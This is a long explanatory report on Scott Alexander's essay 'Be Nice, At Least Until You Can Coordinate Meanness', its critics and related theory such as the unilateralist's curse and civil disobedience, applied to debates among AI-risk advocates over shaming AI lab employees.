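# "Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness" and AI Advocacy Tactics

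## What does the essay argue?

Scott Alexander published the essay *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* on his blog Slate Star Codex in May 2016. Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well and, often, in the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that when people do things you think are wrong, you may argue for rules that would shame or punish them, but you shouldn't shame or punish anyone until the wider group has adopted those rules.

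The essay doesn't discuss AI, but it is relevant because people who fear the technology disagree about tactics. They disagree about whether to denounce and shun people who work at AI labs (the companies that develop the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and about which forms of protest against the labs are acceptable.

Alexander uses "meanness" for any treatment that hurts or coerces someone, from an insult to a prison sentence, including treatment he thinks fully justified. Meanness is coordinated when it follows a rule that a group has adopted and made known, so that people can predict and avoid it. The opposite is unilateral action, where a person or small group acts without the wider group's agreement. Alexander's principle, which this report calls "the norm", is that people may argue for harsher rules but should not enforce them before the group adopts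 them.

The essay grew out of a dispute about moderation on Alexander's blog. Some commenters had been attacking others for perceived misdeeds such as sexual promiscuity, telling them directly that they were bad people. Alexander banned the attackers, and readers objected. Some appealed to free speech. Others made an argument that is harder to answer, that shaming is useful because disapproval may have to enforce norms that nobody wants to write into law.

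The objectors also had a recent example from *Book Review: Albion's Seed* (2016), in which Alexander summarized the historian David Fischer's account of Puritan Massachusetts. Townspeople there stood up in church to declare their misdeeds, and some had to crawl before the congregation begging forgiveness. Teenage pregnancy rates were the lowest in the Western world. The objectors asked why, if shame could enforce chastity so well, it shouldn't be used against racism or homophobia.

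### Why he rejects "always be nice"

Alexander doesn't use the easy reply that people shouldn't shame others because it's unkind. He recalls a friend who thought "be nice" settled nearly every ethical question. By the friend's reasoning, slavery is wrong because enslaving people isn't nice, and the drug war is wrong because kicking down someone's door over a joint of marijuana isn't nice.

He gives four counterexamples to this, in which the right thing to do is plainly not nice. The authorities refuse a man who begs for his driver's license back and promises not to drive drunk an eleventh time. A doctor holds down a screaming baby to vaccinate it. Police arrest a rancher who refuses, for reasons of conscience, to pay taxes. A teacher who had sex with an underage student loses her credential, and with it her career.

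The friend could say that all of these are nice in the long run, since keeping the drunk off the road is nice to the people he would have hit. Alexander thinks that defining "nice" as "whatever leads to the most good overall" turns the friend's position into utilitarianism. The friend then loses the easy argument against the drug war, because its supporters also believe they are producing the greater good.

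So he needs a test that allows some meanness without allowing everyone whatever meanness they believe in. His fairly modest proposal is that meanness is less likely to be excusable if nobody has coordinated it.

### Coordinated meanness is predictable

Both the state and a robber will take the rancher's money by force if necessary, but the state collects taxes on known terms, through one process that applies to everyone. If anyone with a social program in mind could take money from a stranger to pay for it, some of the programs might be excellent. But nobody would know who was coming or how much they would take, and people would live in fear and buy attack dogs.

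Alexander slightly overstates this when he writes that taxation has none of theft's disadvantages. Eric Rall, a commenter on the post, pointed out that people also change their behavior to avoid taxes and pay accountants. But Rall agreed that coordination makes the waste much smaller relative to the good the money does. The norm therefore allows people to campaign for a tax to fund a worthy cause, but not to rob a neighbor for it.

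Libel works the same way. A man whose reputation has been ruined wants the person responsible to suffer. He can act on that desire by suing under a published law or, as men used to do, by gathering some friends to beat the offender up in a dark alley. Anyone can read the libel law and try to follow it, but nobody can tell in advance which remark will offend a man with violent friends.

Most of Alexander's argument rests on a distinction between good laws, which produce a just society, and clear laws, which let people live safely whether or not the laws are good. People want both from a legal system. A clear libel law might strike the wrong balance between reputation and free speech and still spare people from jail or death over a remark they thought was innocent. Alexander accepts that coordination helps with safety but doesn't guarantee justice.

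This lets him turn the Puritan example against the objectors who raised it to show that shaming works. The Puritan code was harsh, but the whole community shared it, and people knew exactly what would bring shame on them. Individuals who shame people on blogs have no shared code, so their readers face as many codes as there are people willing to scold them. A traditionalist might shame a woman for being promiscuous and a believer in free love might shame her for not being promiscuous enough, and nothing she could do would satisfy both.

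Since shame is meant to hurt, Alexander compares this uncoordinated shaming to letting anyone beat up anyone else for breaking an unwritten rule. He expects that would lead to many beatings and little social change. His prediction about social change is a guess, because he has no data on how well uncoordinated shaming works. The essay as a whole relies on examples that readers are supposed to find familiar.

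### Coordinated meanness is rare

The other advantage Alexander claims for coordinated meanness is that there is less of it. One person can be mean unilaterally whenever he wants, but coordinated meanness requires the agreement of a majority, an entire congregation, or whatever body makes the rules. Alexander assumes that a big group of people who argue with one another is harder to rile up than a single lunatic, and he says that anyone who believes in democracy had better assume so too.

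Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and 100 of them want to punish some harmless habit. If everyone may act on their own judgment, those 100 will punish their neighbors for it. If they need a majority, they are 4,901 votes short, and the people with the habit are left alone.

A rule is predictable because the group has published it, and rare because many people had to agree to it. A small club with a strict written code has rules that are very predictable but not very rare, which makes it harder to decide what should count as coordination.

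### Campaigning for a rule and enforcing it alone

The argument depends on the claim that demanding a cruel rule does less damage than carrying it out. Alexander, who is Jewish, illustrates this with his own reactions. If he heard that skinheads were beating up Jews in dark alleys, he would be frightened, since he might be next. If he heard that they were circulating a petition asking Congress to expel all the Jews, he wouldn't be frightened, because he would expect almost nobody to sign. He adds that in a world where most people were signing, he hopes he would have moved to Israel long before. The skinheads' hatred is the same in both cases, but much more would have to happen before the petition could hurt him.

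He doesn't claim that the petition is harmless. He draws a comparison with Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation notorious for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs. If its members had only published pamphlets calling for laws against homosexuality, some gay people might still have felt less wanted, but that would have been far milder than picketing funerals.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander condemns a range of unilateral acts, listing beatings alongside picketing funerals, shaming, harassment, publishing people's private details and getting them fired. Several of these are often legal but still break the norm, and Alexander says he tolerates the people who do them only as far as the First Amendment obliges him to.

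A group can also coordinate without a legislature. Alexander says he finds "safe spaces" attractive, and he interprets them as groups whose members have agreed to shame, shun and expel anyone who violates their norms. Everybody knows the local rules, so people who are expelled can't complain that they had no warning. He sees his own comment section in roughly this way, and he ends the essay by writing down two rules that regulars previously had to infer. Commenters may argue politely that people should shame certain groups, but they may not shame another commenter. They may politely dispute the philosophy behind transgender identity, but they may not misgender a transgender commenter.

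### The limits Alexander sets

The essay opens with a note on how seriously to take it, which describes its idea as one for the toolbox, "not to be followed off a cliff". The body gives more specific warnings.

Coordination is a minimum requirement for a mean policy, and a policy that meets it may still be terrible. Alexander calls the view that anything legal must be ethical "insane" and says that most countries have spent the past few centuries disproving it. Slavery, his friend's first example, was highly coordinated, with statutes and courts behind it. The norm would have stopped a vigilante from enslaving his neighbor, but it would not have shown that the slave code was wrong.

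This safety is also only relative. It depends on the skinheads failing to win over 51% of the population, and in the invented town it ends once they get 5,001 votes. Alexander accepts this because safety has to depend on something, and he would rather trust the truth to win a long argument across a whole society than depend on who is holding a baseball bat.

Where that isn't enough, he points to stronger protections such as the Bill of Rights. Anyone who wants to persecute a religion in the United States needs a constitutional amendment as well as a majority.

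Another is a thought experiment from *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), in which a wizard reveals a chain of unsettled islands and any band of like-minded people can found a community there, as strict or as permissive as they like. A limited common government keeps the communities from attacking one another, makes sure every child learns that the other islands exist, and gives free passage to anyone who wants to leave. There, the skinheads could only found a town without Jews somewhere else, and Alexander tells them they're welcome to go. People are safe because they can always leave, whatever the majority thinks. He grants that protection this complete is utopian.

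### His other writing on niceness

Before the 2016 essay, Alexander wrote a related but angrier one, *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014). It argues against an acquaintance who thought that people with an important cause should use every weapon they have, which Alexander took to include lies and insults. The 2014 essay adds an argument from reciprocity. When Catholics kill Protestants, Protestants soon kill Catholics in return, so the two sides agree to stop, and Alexander calls that agreement civilization. Each side then bans the other's worship whenever it holds power, until they agree to stop that too, which he calls liberalism.

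Alexander wants to extend the truce to malicious lies and harassment, which no court will police. He thinks it can survive partly because cooperative people seek each other out and partly through inherited custom. He admits he can't explain how that custom works and jokingly calls it "divine grace". He would make no exception for a righteous faction, because other factions would then want one too.

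He was stricter on one point in 2014, when the truce he described forbade using the government against your opponents even if you had the votes. Two years later, he lets the skinheads petition the government to act against their opponents, and counts on them losing. He also conceded on Slate Star Codex in 2014 that Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently did not fare well, and that this sort of restraint works only where some community norms already exist.

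Alexander was still refusing exceptions a decade later on his successor blog, Astral Codex Ten. *Some Practical Considerations Before Descending Into An Orgy Of Vengeance* (2024) is about American conservatives who had suffered from campaigns to get people fired for their opinions and wanted to run some of their own. Alexander replies that a rule against doing something to people will never stop anyone if it allows an exception whenever you can think of enough bad things to say about them.

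He is less sure where meanness begins. In a follow-up, *Lukianoff And Defining Cancel Culture*, he imagines a listener who dislikes a podcast and quietly unsubscribes, then one who urges others to unsubscribe, then one who campaigns for the host company to take the show down. Most people would accept the first step and many would object to a later one, but he doesn't say where the line falls.

*The Early Christian Strategy* (2024) suggests that you might be nice even to people who will never return it. This is much more demanding than the 2016 norm, which doesn't require people to love their enemies and allows them to lobby to have those enemies fined. Alexander starts from a tournament that the game theorist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat one another. The winner, called tit-for-tat, cooperated on the first move and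 then copied its opponent's last move. A program that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Yet the early Christians, who nursed pagans through plagues and prayed for their executioners, behaved much like a program that always cooperates, and they took over the Roman Empire.

Alexander sees a partial parallel in liberal societies, which let fascists and communists argue freely for abolishing those societies. He lists nine possible explanations and calls them weak. He doesn't endorse the full strategy, and says he usually leans toward the pragmatists when rationalists and effective altruists disagree over publicity and funding. Soon afterwards, in *Open Thread 356*, he passed on a reader's correction that game theorists had found a strategy that beats tit-for-tat in simulations where players sometimes make mistakes, partly by exploiting players who are too cooperative.

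## Does the argument hold, and what counts as coordination?

Alexander never defines coordination, although most of his argument depends on it. He counts a libel law as coordinated, along with the wishes of 51% of the population, the moral code of a Puritan church, the norms of a safe space and the comment rules on his own blog. These examples aren't much alike. Alexander wrote the blog's rules himself, without a vote, while a majority can want to be mean to someone without having a written rule about what deserves it.

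A Slate Star Codex reader, platzapS, asked whether Alexander had just reinvented the rule of law. Alexander answered that he was referring to it, but that people don't automatically understand it as an argument against shaming. Another commenter, J, divided the rule of law into generality, prospectivity (new rules don't punish past conduct), publicity, consent and due process. A blog owner's written rules meet the publicity requirement but not the consent requirement.

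A commenter called Leif asked whether someone who wants to revive the Puritans' shaming of teenage mothers needs an act of Congress or a local poll with some percentage in favor. Another commenter, grort, replied that it depends on whose behavior you want to change. For an internet forum you ask the moderators, for a school you ask the board, and for a nation you need Congress. This is probably the best reading of the essay, and it adds a condition that Alexander leaves implicit, that a group may make rules only for its own members.

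Without that condition, "coordination" covers too much. A crime syndicate is coordinated, as the commenter Outis pointed out on Slate Star Codex, and so is a harassment campaign. A gang that collects the same protection money every month is also predictable, but the shopkeepers never agreed to join. Another reader, Doug, asked what stopped him and two friends from declaring themselves a community and enforcing its standards. DanielLC replied that nothing did, as long as they enforced them on each other.

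Membership is a less useful test when people can't easily leave. Leaving a country over rules you dislike is harder than ending a friendship, because you also lose the use of things like its roads. Every community also imposes rules on children, who never agreed to belong.

### When the rules conflict

Doug also imagined a town that hates green-eyed people in a state that loves them. Both attitudes are coordinated, and Alexander doesn't say which should win. The wider group could overrule the narrower one, as the Bill of Rights overrules a city council. But safe spaces exist because some people want stricter norms than the rest of society, so the wider group would have to allow some of those norms. This arrangement works tolerably well unless the wider group is the cruel one.

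Subcultures bring back a problem that coordination was meant to solve. If a traditionalist church and a free-love commune each publish a code and then shame everyone in town who breaks it, a woman still can't satisfy both. The codes protect her only if each group doesn't enforce its code on outsiders.

### Unpleasantness and rule-breaking

Alfour (2023) made a related complaint in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, arguing that Alexander conflates being unpleasant with breaking the rules of civil life. Alfour was criticizing the 2014 Slate Star Codex essay on niceness, not the 2016 one.

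Alfour points out that civilization often requires people not to be nice. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from going easy on one another, because customers gain when companies compete. A prosecutor and a defense attorney follow strict professional rules while attacking each other's case as hard as they can, which helps the judge learn more. Alfour thinks science suffers from too much niceness, because a researcher who publicly takes apart a colleague's bad work hurts their own career.

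One reader replied that Alexander never counted disagreement as meanness. You can oppose cutting the budget for animal shelters without screaming that the person who proposed it is a monster. That seems right about the 2014 essay. The criticism this reader was answering applies even less to the 2016 essay, where Alexander allows very unpleasant things, including prison, when they follow a rule.

The distinction is still worth keeping, because people can break rules politely, as a courteous blackmailer does. A scathing review may humiliate a book's author, but authors know that reviewers do this, so it is arguably coordinated by custom. That custom doesn't cover a reviewer who also phones the author's employer.

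### The unilateralist's curse

Alexander assumes that a big group is harder to rile up than one lunatic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show how that could work among well-meaning people in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, but each may misjudge whether the action serves it. A harmful action will then go ahead if just one member mistakenly thinks it is beneficial. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

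Suppose each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that all get it right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the act needs approval from at least six of the ten, the chance falls to about 0.015%.

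Alexander doesn't cite the paper, so it only illustrates his point, and it does so imperfectly. The people in the model all mean well, but skinheads don't. Also, one man releasing rabbits can cause the whole disaster, whereas one person shaming a stranger usually does a small part of the damage a crowd would do.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that errors are independent, because people read the same news and repeat the same rumors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a false rumor fools all ten people at once, and that otherwise they err independently, just often enough to keep each person's overall chance of error at 10%. The chance that somebody acts falls to about 45%, but the chance that a majority approves rises to about 5%. Requiring a majority then makes a mistaken action about nine times less likely, rather than several thousand times, and it wouldn't help at all if the ten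 always erred together.

Majority rule can also block good acts. Suppose each person has only a 30% chance of recognizing that an act is good. If anyone may act alone, there is a 97% chance that somebody will, but a majority will approve the act less than 5% of the time. When each person has a 90% chance of recognizing a good act, a majority approves it more than 99% of the time. So waiting for a majority rarely prevents good acts when most people judge well, but usually does when most of them are wrong.

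Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite curse. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good act, the chance that at least one vetoes it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any one of five countries can block a resolution.

Under their remedy, the principle of conformity, people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can pool their information or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a person who alone can act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people can act, each should wait until the estimate is one standard deviation above zero. They can also leave the decision to a law or a vote while still thinking it mistaken, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". That is very close to Alexander's norm.

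Bostrom and colleagues also face his problem of deciding who counts as a member. If three people are able to act and millions will live with the result, a vote among the three may not be enough.

They also concede that history may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against it. One reply is that people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. Another is that a wider electorate, including the public, might have voted for the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this concession to mean that the historical record doesn't support the principle. The paper itself says only that it isn't clear whether conformity would have done more good than harm.

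### Somebody has to go first

On Slate Star Codex, a social conservative called Thursday argued that norms mostly don't change through discussion. Instead, people try shaming someone for something, and if bystanders let them do it, a new norm begins to form. Many norms were never passed by a legislature. Another commenter observed that no law stops a professor from teaching shirtless, but doing so would be foolish.

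This is a serious problem for Alexander, because groups often adopt informal norms by enforcing them. If everyone waited for the group to adopt a norm before enforcing it, many of these norms would never start.

Amelia Kelly illustrated the objection by imagining a society that routinely eats plainly sentient babies. Under the norm, opponents could argue philosophically against the practice but couldn't seriously try to stop any individual from doing it, and the question might come to seem like an interesting thought experiment.

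The best reply in the thread came from Forlorn Hopes, who asked what happens if you're wrong. Perhaps the people you take for baby-eaters are drawing a harmless drop of blood for medical reasons. Many people sincerely believe that abortion is as bad as Kelly's example, and a rule that lets her act on her certainty would also let them act. Requiring people to persuade others before they act filters out some of these mistakes.

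Another commenter, Desertopa, added that if you can't organize opposition to baby-eating, scattered acts of opposition probably won't end it either, but they might save a few babies. The Underground Railroad, the network that helped enslaved people escape from the American South, was worth running even though it didn't end slavery.

Breaking an old rule is different from enforcing a new one. A Black student who sits down at a whites-only lunch counter breaks the rule but doesn't punish anybody. Alexander's norm covers punishment and coercion, so it doesn't apply to many first movers. It does restrain people who want to make something newly shameful, the group Thursday had in mind. They could begin with mild disapproval, but Alexander is unsure where meanness starts, so it's hard to say how much disapproval the norm allows.

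### When the majority is cruel

Alexander's skinheads are harmless only as long as they keep losing, and Simon Penner replied that skinheads, or people like them, have won before. He added that mobs can be easy to rile up, and that a coordinated group should meet a higher standard than a lone attacker because it can do far more damage. Orphan Wilde asked who would stop such a group, since once 51% of people want something, many of the rest won't care either way.

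Alexander's defenders on Slate Star Codex answered that uncoordinated meanness is worse. JBeshir compared it to a war in which each side keeps raising the punishment to outdo the other, and preferred even a tyranny of the majority. Furslid argued that a predictable tyranny at least has limits. The segregation laws of the American South, bad as they were, didn't carry the death penalty, but lynch mobs killed people.

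That is a fair comparison between two evils, but it exposes a gap in the argument from predictability. Knowing the rules keeps you safe only if you can obey them, as you can with a libel law. Jews can't stop being Jewish to comply with a law against Jews, so the warning gives them only time to leave, if they can afford to and another country will admit them.

Alexander treats coordination as only a minimum requirement, but it gives almost no protection to people the majority targets for who they are. Constitutional rights protect them only if officials enforce those rights.

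### People who can't coordinate

Coordination also takes time, contacts and somebody in authority who will listen. On Slate Star Codex, drethelin gave the example of a bullied child whose teacher didn't see what happened and has no good way to find out. Adults have a similar problem, since someone who is punched may have to choose between letting it go and pressing charges that could put the attacker in jail for months.

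Tracy W answered that the law lets people use proportionate force in self-defense, so a coordinated rule can authorize an individual to act before any official arrives. This works quite well for the bully case, but it doesn't help people whom the rule-makers have shut out.

In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King Jr. (1963) wrote about people in that position. He was in jail for leading protests against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, and was answering local clergymen who thought the protests untimely. He said the city's white leaders had left Black residents with no alternative. King noted that in some Alabama counties Black people were a majority but not one was registered to vote, so they had Alexander's 51% and still couldn't change the law.

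King set out four steps for a nonviolent campaign, rather than leaving everyone to do as they saw fit: establish the facts, negotiate, prepare oneself, and only then take direct action. In Birmingham, the preparation included workshops where volunteers asked themselves whether they could take a blow without hitting back. King and the other organizers planned the protests for the Easter shopping season to pressure merchants, then postponed them because of a mayoral election.

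King also said that people who broke the law had to do it openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. He thought that someone who did so was showing the highest respect for law. This answers much of Alexander's worry about safety, because the protester doesn't appoint himself judge of his neighbors and is the one who risks jail. The boycott is harder to fit under the norm, since its purpose was to cost merchants money before the city had agreed to change anything.

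Birmingham also had the conflict of rules that Doug imagined. City ordinances required segregation, while the Supreme Court had ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. King urged people to obey the Court and break the local laws. He chose between them using a test that has no equivalent in Alexander's norm, rather than by which body was larger. He called a law unjust if a majority imposed it on a minority without being bound by it, or if the minority had no vote in making it.

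The philosopher John Rawls turned similar ideas into a theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show their general loyalty to the law by accepting the legal consequences. Rawls meant the theory for a nearly just, democratic society, so it's debatable how well it fits Alabama in 1963.

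Rawls thought such disobedience was normally justified under three conditions. The injustice must be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the right to vote. Ordinary appeals to the majority must have failed, although people needn't exhaust every legal option if further attempts would be pointless. And if many groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they may have to agree to limit the total amount of disobedience so that respect for law doesn't collapse.

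So Rawls asks even lawbreakers to coordinate, but with other dissenters and without waiting for the majority's permission. That gives people a way to act after they have argued and lost, which Alexander's norm doesn't. It also relies heavily on their judgment, because they must decide for themselves whether the injustice is clear enough, and people who are badly wrong can feel as sure as King did.

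## Should people who work at AI labs be shamed?

Seven web searches turned up no one citing the 2016 essay by name in a dispute about AI. Someone may still have done so, since much of the arguing happens on X or in private. But people who fear AI have argued at length about whether to shame lab employees, and they often repeat Alexander's reasoning without mentioning him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, makes the argument closest to Alexander's. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) wants states to forbid everybody from building superintelligence. He wants Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fear only state force that Altman can predict and avoid. Alexander makes a very similar case for preferring a libel law to a beating in an alley, though the similarity doesn't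 show that Yudkowsky took the idea from him.

### The case for stigma

In mid-2025, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a LessWrong post urging people to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that they also needed the courage to stigmatize the people responsible. He wanted them to ostracize those who lead, fund, staff or defend the AI industry, and to call those people evil. He included people who do safety work at the labs, whose work he regards as public relations.

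Miller's main argument is that people who warn that the labs may kill everyone's children lose credibility if they stay friendly with the housemates and old classmates who work there. Miller reasons that if someone threatens your children, you denounce him and rally your neighbors against him, so staying friendly makes the warning look insincere.

He also thinks that laws against AI development would fail without stigma. Enforcing a ban would require force against people with strong incentives to disobey, and he expects police and soldiers to refuse to use it unless they already think the ban is righteous. He says safety advocates have tried gentler methods for a decade, talking to developers and taking jobs inside the companies, but AI still advances faster than the work on making it safe. He would let disgraced lab workers redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers.

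On the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Miller had already proposed a "moral backlash" to slow AI. He cites the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons as precedents, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they mostly attached stigma to a practice or a weapon rather than to people. Shaming researchers is largely untested because, as another commenter pointed out, the campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies, executives and politicians but not researchers.

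Holly Elmore leads the American branch of PauseAI, which seeks a halt to frontier AI development through lawful protest and lobbying. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she predicts that effective altruism will split into a camp for the AI industry and a camp against it. She tells readers who sympathize with the labs that they are the hardest people to convince, and that she no longer thinks it's worth her time to try. Her decision doesn't violate the norm, since she is leaving a conversation and not punishing anyone.

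A similar farewell, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, drew a complaint from a reader who donates to PauseAI. The donor agreed that effective altruists who work on AI development should stop, but thought it unfair to blame the whole movement for them.

### The work and the person

Several people who replied to Miller shared his view of the labs but rejected his tactic. One commenter, TsviBT, was happy to tell a researcher that his work is evil, or that he will be responsible for killing everyone if he ignores the experts' warnings. TsviBT wouldn't normally tell the researcher that he *is* evil, because that escalates the conflict and makes it harder for the researcher to change his mind gradually. TsviBT cited a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for some hooligans to die, and his wife, Berurya, points out that a psalm asks for sins to cease, not sinners.

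Another commenter, Ben, worried about wrongly calling someone evil. When you call someone evil, you are telling other people to distrust him and take away his power. If you turn out to be wrong, you can't undo that by saying "oops", and Ben thought you would owe the person something significant.

Ben thinks most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in history, and he said it would probably be reasonable for a body like the UN to prosecute and imprison them. But he doubted that most of them would do terrible things in other circumstances. Miller said this was his own view in gentler words. Ben's view is closer to Alexander's, though, because he hesitates to have private individuals insult lab employees even though he would accept a public body imprisoning them.

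Some of the people Miller wanted to shame also replied in the thread. One of them, Drake, works at Anthropic on making its models more capable. He believes this work lowers the risk of extinction, though he puts the chance that it's a horrible mistake at about 25%. He thought moral criticism should be aimed at specific acts, such as a company going back on a commitment or an employee misstating his beliefs to win favor. Drake argued that taking a job at a lab usually isn't such an act, because the people who do it don't believe it causes the harm Miller believes it does.

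Miller called this special pleading. He argued that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that lab employees have heard the warnings from their own chief executives. He is right that many of them can't claim ignorance. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the danger, Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend).

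But people who know about the danger can still disagree about what to do. *Agrippa's Shortform*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes several of the older arguments for joining a lab: less careful people will take the jobs if safety-minded people stay away, safety research may require knowledge of future systems, and a few leading labs may find it easier than many to agree on a delay. If these arguments are wrong, the people who believe them may be doing enormous damage, but their mistake is about consequences, and an argument could correct it.

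### Whom would shame persuade?

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he was one of the people the tactic was supposed to deter and that he doubted it would work. By then the thread had turned to whether Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, was evil or merely a careerist. Barak, who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison to Eichmann abhorrent and said it didn't make him want to talk to the people making it.

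This is one man's testimony, and anyone threatened with shame has a reason to say that shame doesn't work. But it does show what advocates might lose by using the tactic. Barak was reading the forum to hear from people who disagreed with him, and he had preordered Soares's forthcoming book.

Shame might still work on the public, but a commenter called Knight warned that calling someone evil starts a "moral duel", in which onlookers must decide which of you is the bad guy. You'll probably win if 90% of people already agree with you, but if only 1% do, you'll use up credibility that you need for recruiting. Knight compared Miller's plan to militant vegans calling meat-eaters murderers.

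Miller replied that most people already fear AI and only need to learn that they are the majority. Knight himself had cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. Another commenter thought the vegan comparison was misleading, because most people eat meat but hardly anyone builds advanced AI, so attacking AI developers doesn't accuse the audience. That is a good reason to expect less backlash. But people can want the government to reduce the risk without wanting to shun those who work at AI labs.

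Shaming individual researchers also has the problem that labs can replace them. In a later LessWrong thread, a commenter who wanted the labs stopped by law said he wasn't trying to persuade researchers, because there would always be others lining up for the money. If he's right, driving out a researcher slows a lab only to the extent that the replacement is less skilled. Most of the benefit of shaming would then have to come from helping to get a law passed.

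Others have asked employees to act from inside the labs. While other posts told OpenAI's staff that they were morally obliged to quit, *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* asked them to stop working well. One reader replied that corporate sabotage may sometimes be justified, but that sabotaging anyone you consider unethical sets the bar far too low and would leave society badly dysfunctional. This resembles Alexander's argument against letting everyone rob a neighbor for a good cause.

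*Safety researchers should take public stance* makes the milder request that researchers say openly what they think of the race to superintelligence. One person who responded opposed a ban or pause, but still thought labs need a culture in which employees feel free to speak about such things.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. A movement that had spent the previous year shunning these people might have found it harder to get their signatures. Miller could answer that signing a letter is much easier than quitting.

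### Does enmity lead to catastrophe?

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that hostile talk is dangerous because promoting enmity leads to conflict, which leads to catastrophe. Groups are more likely to try to destroy each other if they expect to have to, and more likely to look for a deal if they expect to find one. So telling two leaders that they hate each other can help make it true, even if the speaker sincerely believes it.

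According to the post, how much harm such talk does depends on who hears it. Alice does little harm if she privately tells an unconnected colleague that the leaders of two groups hate each other, but she may do a lot if she announces it to one of those leaders on social media. The real example is a message in which Yudkowsky told the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that AI company leaders would discard him like used toilet paper if they could.

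The post doesn't try to prove that the harm outweighs the benefits of speaking openly, and readers had several objections. One was that enmity is often one-sided. If a lab already treats you as an enemy, you may be worse off for not noticing, and someone who warns you is doing you a favor. Another reader argued that people who weigh every remark for its effect on relationships will end up hiding important facts. For example, officials plan AI summits assuming the heads of the labs can work together, so they need to know if two lab heads can't stand each other.

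A third reader said that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity, so they are enemies whatever anyone calls them. The reply was that you can stop someone without telling him he's a murderer. A person who accepts that label may feel free to do other things that murderers do, and people who might have talked him out of his work may decide he can't be persuaded.

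Another LessWrong post, which used Greenpeace as its example, takes nearly the opposite view. Its author wants people to be quicker to identify enemies but to stay cordial and professional with them. In the comments, he argued that the LessWrong community had helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for years because it never clearly saw them as opponents. For instance, users recommended safety jobs at OpenAI and were pleased when the researcher Paul Christiano worked there on training models with human feedback, a method that later helped make ChatGPT possible. He thinks people who had seen OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to turn any research, including safety research, into better products.

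This is easier to reconcile with the norm than Miller's proposal, because you can stop sending a company recruits without insulting anybody who works there. But the author also rejected a demand that people who criticize a real person or organization meet journalistic standards of sourcing, because he thought it would bias the community toward praise. His critic replied that strict standards make criticism better without making it gentler. The critic would have accepted an attack on Greenpeace twice as harsh if the author had backed it up.

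### Alexander's own position

Alexander has mostly favored cooperating with the labs. In 2022 he asked on Astral Codex Ten why people who worry about AI didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He considered mild hostility, such as glaring at a friend who takes a job advancing AI. His arguments against it were that the leading labs were unusually sympathetic to safety and that slowing them might give the lead to someone more reckless.

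Scott Alexander was more suspicious by 2023, when he compared an OpenAI statement about its plans to an oil company's promises about the climate. Some readers wanted him to go further. One wrote, in reply to *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* on the EA Forum, that the labs were the real extinction risk and that effective altruists should treat them accordingly.

He has been harshest toward other safety advocates. On X in 2026, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists of being too strategic, spinning what they said and playing down their fears to gain influence. He had in mind Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a cluster of people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He argued that society can't make sense of a danger when the experts on it are visibly playing politics, and that they should just tell people what they think.

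Alexander replied that this was untrue. Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of doom at 50%. Alexander thought every available strategy was likely to fail, so the movement should try many at once. He accused MIRI and a few PauseAI people of sabotaging every strategy but their own to force everyone to adopt it, and said he felt like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". If they had got their way, he argued, Anthropic would never have existed and the race would be between companies that cared less about safety.

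That complaint recalls the truce in his 2014 essay on niceness, but he didn't cite that essay or the 2016 one. His complaint was also a public attack on his own allies, the same behavior he was objecting to.

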